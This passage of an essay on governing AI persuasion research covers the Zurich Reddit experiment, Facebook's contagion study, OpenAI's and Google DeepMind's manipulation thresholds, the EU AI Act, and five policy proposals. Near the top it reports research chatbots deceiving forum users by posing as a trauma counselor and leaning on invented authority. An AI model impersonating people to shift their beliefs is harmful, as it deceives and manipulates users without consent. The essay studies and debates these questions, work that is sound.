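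In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, does accept research without consent under certain conditions. The risk must be no greater than in daily life, there must be no other way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be worth the loss of consent. Researchers must then explain what they did and why to participants as soon as possible, and let them withdraw their data. They also need permission from whoever looks after the community, just as they would ask a school's administration before studying its pupils.

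Hurst thinks the study probably didn't qualify as low-risk because the AI posed as a trauma counselor, but admits that a committee might not have foreseen this. A language model generates its text during the experiment, so a committee that approves a plan can't know what participants will read. This gave the researchers a strong reason to return to the committee when they changed their method.

### Should anyone publish the results?

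The moderators wanted the paper suppressed because they feared that publishing it would encourage more researchers to experiment on online communities. They also thought that losing a paper was a fair penalty for breaking a community's rules, and they doubted that the results were new. The university held that important findings should be published even if the researchers had conducted the study badly.

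The decision not to publish did little to stop the findings from spreading. The draft had already circulated, and news reports repeated its claim that personalized AI had outperformed 99 percent of human commenters. But reviewers lost the chance to demand the full data and ask about the 583 missing posts. Losing credit for the study may have deterred the researchers, but readers were left with a dramatic figure that nobody could properly check.

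Jaidka and Ahmed instead studied only what the bots wrote, arguing that ignoring such episodes does nothing to reduce the risk of AI manipulation. Their work gave the original team no publication and involved no new contact with users. They also reported a finding absent from the draft, that the bots relied far more on claims of authority than human commenters had in earlier studies of the forum. They could not tell which tactics worked without analyzing the replies and deltas of people who never agreed to take part.

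This seems a better way to handle tainted results than publishing them as usual or withholding them. The moderators' objection still applies to any reuse that rewards the researchers or exposes users, and users should have a chance to remove their data first. Such reuse also depends on someone releasing the material, which in this case was done by the forum's moderators, not the university or the researchers.

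### Facebook's experiment and the gaps in consent rules

Many scholars compared the case with Facebook's "emotional contagion" study, published in 2014. For one week in 2012, Facebook changed the number of positive or negative posts in the news feeds of about 689,000 people, without their knowledge, to learn whether this altered the mood of their own posts. The mood changed slightly. Facebook defended the research as important but later admitted conducting it the wrong way.

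Academics from Cornell University worked on the paper with a Facebook researcher. Cornell's ethics board did not review the experiment because Facebook had run it and collected the data itself. As a private company, Facebook was not required to use an ethics board. A study with university scholars among its authors could therefore appear in a scientific journal even though no university board had considered whether participants should be asked for consent.

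In Zurich, a university committee examined the plan and gave sensible advice, but nobody had to follow it. Even a binding decision might not have been enough, because the lead researcher had left the university before the experiment began. Making committee decisions binding would not have affected Facebook's experiment, which never reached a committee, and extending the American rules to companies would not have helped in Zurich.

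The harm also differed, and the number of people in each experiment is a poor measure of it. Facebook rearranged real posts from people's friends, while the Zurich accounts deceived individuals with invented traumas and beliefs. In The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025), Casey Fiesler, a Colorado scholar, said the Reddit case "felt a lot more personal".

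Both experiments also affected people beyond those whose behavior the researchers measured. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether r/changemyview's members would still trust that they were arguing with humans. The usual consent form doesn't cover that harm, because no member can agree to it for the others. Hurst's rule about asking a community's authorities comes from research in villages, where the person to ask is easier to identify. Even Project Revere's researchers usually told local officials before dropping leaflets.

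## Ways to govern AI persuasion research

The University of Zurich's ethics committee could not stop the Reddit experiment, and its job was to protect the participants, not to consider how others might later use a persuasive chatbot. Companies and the European Union (EU) have written rules on such uses, but these mostly govern products. The closest American model for reviewing the uses of knowledge itself comes from biology.

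### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

In December 2023 OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, a set of tests for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. The framework tracked four risks: persuasion, cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons (OpenAI, 2023). It rated a model's persuasiveness by how much human effort it could match.

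| Level | What the model's content could match |
|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article |
| Medium | A typical op-ed, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Persuasion that could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI promised to release only models rated medium risk or lower with their safeguards in place. It considered effort as well as skill, because strong persuasion normally takes people a lot of work and a model could produce it with very little.

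The chatbots that beat elite debaters in the 2026 British study are above medium on this scale, at least in text conversations. It is hard to say whether they are high, since OpenAI did not explain how to measure a country-wide change agent.

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (roughly, impossible with the tools of 2021) and either instantaneous or irremediable. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not say which criteria they fail.

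The most likely answer is severity, since a manipulated election can do great damage without killing anyone. OpenAI may also have thought the harm was reversible. Later evidence partly supports that view, since AI's effect on opinions mostly faded in the British experiments. But a shift that lasts only a week could still decide an election held that week.

OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and cited its work on standards and state laws for labeling the source of online content. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies on three controls instead of tests before release: the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave; limits on using its tools for political campaigns and lobbying; and investigations of misuse.

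*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that experts were divided. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might stop tracking a risk just as their models were approaching it. Her worry had some basis, since *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (Axios, 2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium risk. Under the 2023 rules, the next level up would have blocked a release.

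An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the change, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a chemical attack. The first reason now looks weak, because the British researchers measured the persuasiveness of 19 models in randomized experiments. The second is stronger, because a high persuasiveness score could also describe a good vaccination campaign. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to respond to AI persuasion but thought this "does not get OpenAI off the hook".

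OpenAI was still using its 2025 framework on September 1, 2026, when its *Path to Astra* applied the framework to a new model. In August, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but because of cyber risks.

Manipulation has since returned in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on May 28, 2026 to show how it meets European and Californian law. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for the other three risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release. OpenAI probably added the category because of EU law, since California's legal definition of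 catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation.

### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own safety framework. The current version, 3.1, is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April 2026. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and could reasonably be expected to cause severe extra harm compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory.

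Google tests a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It sets an alert level that should give warning before a model reaches the threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, staff must add safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must approve it.

A Google DeepMind representative told Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) that the company had built new tests for persuasion risk with human participants. In the method Google DeepMind (2026) describes, researchers record people's attitudes and randomly assign them to a comparison without AI or to a conversation in which a model steers them, either explicitly or not. They then measure attitudes and behavior again and debrief everyone.

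Google requires the safeguards only for external release, not for internal use or further development, so its framework does little to limit persuasion research at Google itself. Google can also consider whether a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add less risk. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk considers the update an improvement but criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

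Google recommends less security for manipulative models than for models that can automate AI research, because manipulation causes harm more slowly and societies can defend themselves against it. OpenAI used a similar argument about society's role to justify leaving persuasion out of its framework. Google's choice to set a threshold for manipulation seems better, since even a vague threshold obliges somebody to keep testing for it.

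### The European Union's ban and code of practice

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI. A practice must meet several conditions together to violate the ban, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
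3. Its aim or effect is to materially distort people's behavior.
4. It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A company can break the EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation without meaning to manipulate anyone, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

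The harm condition probably excludes a lot of political persuasion. A shopping assistant that secretly talked a diabetic out of buying insulin would be a strong candidate for meeting it. The hidden arguments about basic income in the American field experiment would probably not meet it, even if a company had used them on its customers, because a 1-point change of opinion is hard to call a significant harm to anybody. Many such shifts together can damage an election or a public debate, but a regulator would struggle to trace that damage to one product.

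Article 2 of the Act exempts AI systems developed and used only for scientific research. It also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act's general exceptions apply to the banned practices. An EU member's army could therefore use AI for a secret campaign like the American one against the Sinovac vaccine without breaking the ban, although other laws might apply.

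The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the companies that build the most capable models. Independent experts drafted its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). The chairs describe the code as a voluntary way to meet duties in the AI Act, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but the duties are binding.

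In April 2025 some members of the European Parliament complained that a draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice had made it optional to test whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. In the final text, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that companies must always assess, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The others are loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Companies have to estimate how likely and severe each risk is, and add safeguards until they judge it acceptable. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that they also write scenarios of how the harm might happen.

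Nobody has settled what makes a good manipulation scenario. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of companies that signed the code has discussed how to identify such scenarios.

| Rule | Does it govern university research? | Does it govern products? | Does it reach military use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Common Rule | Yes, mainly if federally funded | No | It covers military research on people but not authorized security operations |
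| Google's manipulation threshold | No | Yes, Google's own models | Only through models Google supplies |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | No | Yes, OpenAI's own models | Only through models OpenAI supplies |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Mostly exempt | Yes | Exempt if exclusively military |
| EU code of practice | No | Yes, the most capable models | It is aimed at developers, not armies |

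A university team that finds a more persuasive way to instruct a chatbot can publish it without anyone having to ask who will use it.

### How biology reviews dangerous knowledge

American ethics boards are not supposed to weigh the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, but the government has asked universities to do something similar in biology. This policy grew out of a dispute over bird flu. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 virus that spread through the air between ferrets. A federal advisory board first asked journals to withhold details of the methods, then in March 2012 supported publishing revised papers. The government issued its first policy on dual-use research in the life sciences that month and gave universities a formal role in 2014.

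Under the 2014 policy, a project went through a review if it matched two lists. One named 15 dangerous agents and toxins, including the Ebola virus, anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin. The other named seven effects, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment.

1. The lead researcher told the university that the work involved a listed agent and might produce a listed effect.
2. A university committee with at least five members decided whether someone could directly misuse the results to cause serious, widespread harm.
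3. If so, the university informed the agency that funded the work and drafted a plan to reduce the risk. The plan might change the experiment, add security or limit how researchers communicated the results.
4. The agency approved the plan, and the university reviewed it every year.

A university that took federal money for life-science research had to follow the policy even for listed work that the government did not fund.

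In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. It covered many more agents and nine effects, and it added a second category for work that could create or enhance a pathogen capable of starting a pandemic. Work in that category needed review by a federal department as well as the university.

On May 5, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran and paused it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. Violators could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order also asked for a plan to control research that received no federal money. The deadline for the new policy passed in September without a replacement, leaving universities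 with a review system that the White House had already decided to rewrite.

Even when it was most settled, this system relied on a short list of things that are dangerous in nearly anyone's hands, and persuasion research has no such list. Biologists can name a virus, keep it in a locked freezer and track who has access. The most effective ingredient in the British chatbot experiments was a request to use facts and evidence, which anyone can type and which could not sensibly go on a list of dangerous agents.

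The danger also depends heavily on who is speaking, who is listening and why. Regulating research by topic would not work either, since the same argument about a sales tax may be harmless in a survey and illegal in a foreign influence campaign.

A list of activities would be more practical. It might include training a model on records of which replies changed people's minds, trying to persuade people who have not agreed to take part, and testing messages on a population that the sponsor is trying to influence. The first would have covered the 2025 British study, whose results defenders needed to know, so the listed activities would have to be reviewed rather than banned.

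### Full disclosure of sponsors

Researchers would name every funder of a study in the paper and on the consent form. They would count free computing and model access as funding, list authors' jobs with the sponsor, and disclose any right the sponsor had to read the results first.

The Defense Department already accepts much of this in its rules on consent forms, as it did in Minerva's rules on publications. Medical journals have long asked authors about funding and other interests.

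Disclosing a study's sponsor is easy to administer, but it can make research harder to do. People may answer an army's questions differently or refuse to answer, as some Chileans refused surveys after Project Camelot. Some readers will also dismiss a sound result because the Pentagon paid for it.

Project Revere supports the proposal. If Stuart Dodd had named the Air Force as the funder in his early article, the findings would have been the same, but readers could have seen more easily which questions were missing.

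### Independent civilian funding

One option is for a public agency or foundation with no use of its own for the results to choose projects on the advice of outside scholars. Companies and defense ministries could contribute to a common fund but would not select the studies.

Joy Rohde argues for civilian money in international affairs because it supports neglected questions. The same argument applies to persuasion research, where these questions would include how people resist a chatbot and what happens to a community after many of its members have talked to one.

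Online experiments cost little compared with weapons or laboratories, so money is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. Protecting the funder from politics is harder, as the National Science Foundation's recent cuts show. A private foundation is safer from Congress but answers mainly to its trustees.

Civilian money isn't necessarily neutral, since the Ford Foundation seems to have steered scholars more firmly than the Navy did. Having several funders with different interests may protect AI persuasion research better than finding a single neutral one.

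### Review of likely uses

A committee separate from the ethics board would ask who is likely to use a study's results, what the results would let them do that they could not do before, and whom that might hurt. It could approve the study, ask for changes or advise against it. The review would work best before the funding arrives, while the design is still easy to change.

In an essay for the Stimson Center, Rohde calls for "deliberate, systematic, and ongoing accounting" of the harms that work with security agencies may cause to social science, to the United States, and to people abroad who are the targets of American interventions. Ongoing accounting matters because a sponsor's plans can change after a committee has approved a project.

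The main drawback is the power it gives to the committee. Members would have to guess about the future, and they could easily mistake a finding they dislike for a dangerous one. Ithiel de Sola Pool called the much milder draft rules of 1980 censorship. Reviewers would also work more slowly than researchers, who can test a new model within days of its release.

The State Department's review after Camelot is a discouraging precedent because it mostly guarded against embarrassment and its reviewers worked for one of the interested parties. A better committee would include people from the groups under study, or at least someone who could speak for a foreign audience. It would be hard to find such people and even harder to give them real power.

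### Staged release of models and data

Researchers would publish their main findings at once but hold back the parts that would help a manipulator most, such as trained models and conversations labeled with how much each person's opinion changed. Vetted scholars could use these under supervision. Researchers would release them more widely once defenses had improved or similar tools had become common.

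The UK AI Security Institute already withholds most of its transcripts, both for this reason and to protect privacy.

Limiting transcripts to vetted scholars puts much of the burden on critics, because work like that of Claire Wardle and colleagues depends on released transcripts. Whoever vets the scholars also gains influence over which criticism appears.

OpenAI tried staged release with GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. In February it held back the largest version, partly out of fear that people would use it to write fake news. In August two computer science graduates published their own copy. OpenAI released the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers about nine months to study ways of detecting the model's text, but it could not have kept the model from the public for long. Holding back a set of labeled conversations might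 work better, since an outsider would have to pay thousands of people to recreate it.

### Limits on military sponsorship

Universities or legislators could refuse military money for all persuasion research or only for some kinds, such as research on covert persuasion or studies of populations that the sponsor wants to influence.

The students who opposed the Cambridge Project wanted limits of this kind, and the board of the American Anthropological Association took a similar view of work with combat brigades in Iraq and Afghanistan.

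A broad limit would also stop protective work, such as Minerva's studies of hostile states' influence campaigns.

The Mansfield Amendment weakens the case for the proposal, at least in its simplest form. It required military-funded research to have a direct military purpose, a rule that favors counterinsurgency research over basic psychology. A limit based on the wrong feature of a study can remove the least worrying work first. Johan Galtung's test is whether a study's design takes one side, which is harder to write into law but much closer to what critics objected to.

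### Does restriction drive the work into secrecy?

Opponents of these proposals argue that governments will study persuasion anyway. If universities refuse, the work will move to contractors and classified offices, where fewer people can check it. Hostile states will continue their own research, and democracies will know less about how to defend themselves.

The aftermath of Camelot supports the part about secrecy well, although the Pentagon was reacting to scandal as much as to rules. The Katzenbach ban on hidden payments to private organizations shows another possibility, since it still allowed open contracts.

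The defense argument is harder to test. The British studies showed publicly that AI can persuade people, which helps governments prepare, but it is less clear that defenders need a university to build the most persuasive AI possible. Google writes in its framework that some safeguards do little good unless the whole industry adopts them. That is a reason to seek common rules, but it also gives companies a convenient excuse to wait.

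The objection is weak against disclosure and civilian funding, because neither forbids research on any subject. It is stronger against a review of likely uses, because a sponsor can avoid a slow committee by hiring a company, and strongest against limits on military sponsorship. Applying the rules to everyone who spends public funds would partly answer it, since contractors would then face the same conditions as universities.

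### One study, five proposals

Suppose a Pentagon research office offers a university $1.5 million to find out whether a chatbot persuades people better when it knows their age, job and politics. The team plans to recruit 6,000 consenting American adults. A third will talk to a personalized chatbot, a third to a generic one, and a third to a chatbot that discusses cooking. The arguments will concern US military bases abroad. The team also wants to train a model to predict which replies persuade which kinds of people.

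**Disclosure.** The consent form names the Pentagon, as the department's rules already require. Some people decline to take part, and those who stay may be friendlier to the armed forces than the average American. All three groups see the same form, so comparing them is still fair, but the results are less representative of the whole country. The paper must also mention that an AI company supplied its model for free.

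**Civilian funding.** The Pentagon gives the money to a civilian agency, whose reviewers notice that the planned study is too small. Earlier British results suggest that personalization adds less than half a point on a 100-point scale. If people's answers shift with a standard deviation of 20 points, comparing two groups of 2,000 gives a margin of error of about 1.2 points, too wide to detect that gain. A reliable test would need about 25,000 people in each group. Paying 50,000 people $15 an hour for ten minutes would cost $125,000 before fees, which the budget allows. The agency also adds a group the Pentagon had not requested, which gets a short lesson on resisting AI persuasion.

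**Review of likely uses.** The committee does not object to measuring the average effect, since a small gain from personalization is already public knowledge. It asks the team to drop the model that predicts which replies work on whom, because a propagandist could use it immediately. It also replaces the topic of military bases, on which the sponsor wants a particular answer, with local questions such as bus fares.

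Under **staged release**, the team publishes the averages, the questionnaire and the analysis code immediately. Approved scholars can read the conversations on a secure computer after personal details have been removed. The Pentagon gets access on the same terms and at the same time as everyone else, so that critics don't have to wait for data the sponsor already has.

**Limits on military sponsorship.** A complete ban on military funding would end the study at the university. A rule like the original Mansfield Amendment could also stop it, because arguments about bus fares have no obvious military function. The same rule would allow a study of how to persuade foreign soldiers to surrender. Galtung's test would probably allow the revised study, though the version about military bases would have been less likely to pass.

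If the university turns the money down, the Pentagon can offer the original plan to a contractor. The contractor's volunteers would still have to give informed consent and learn who was paying, because those duties apply to any such research the department funds. But the contractor could train the model that predicts which replies persuade which people, and the department could keep it without telling the volunteers what it was for.
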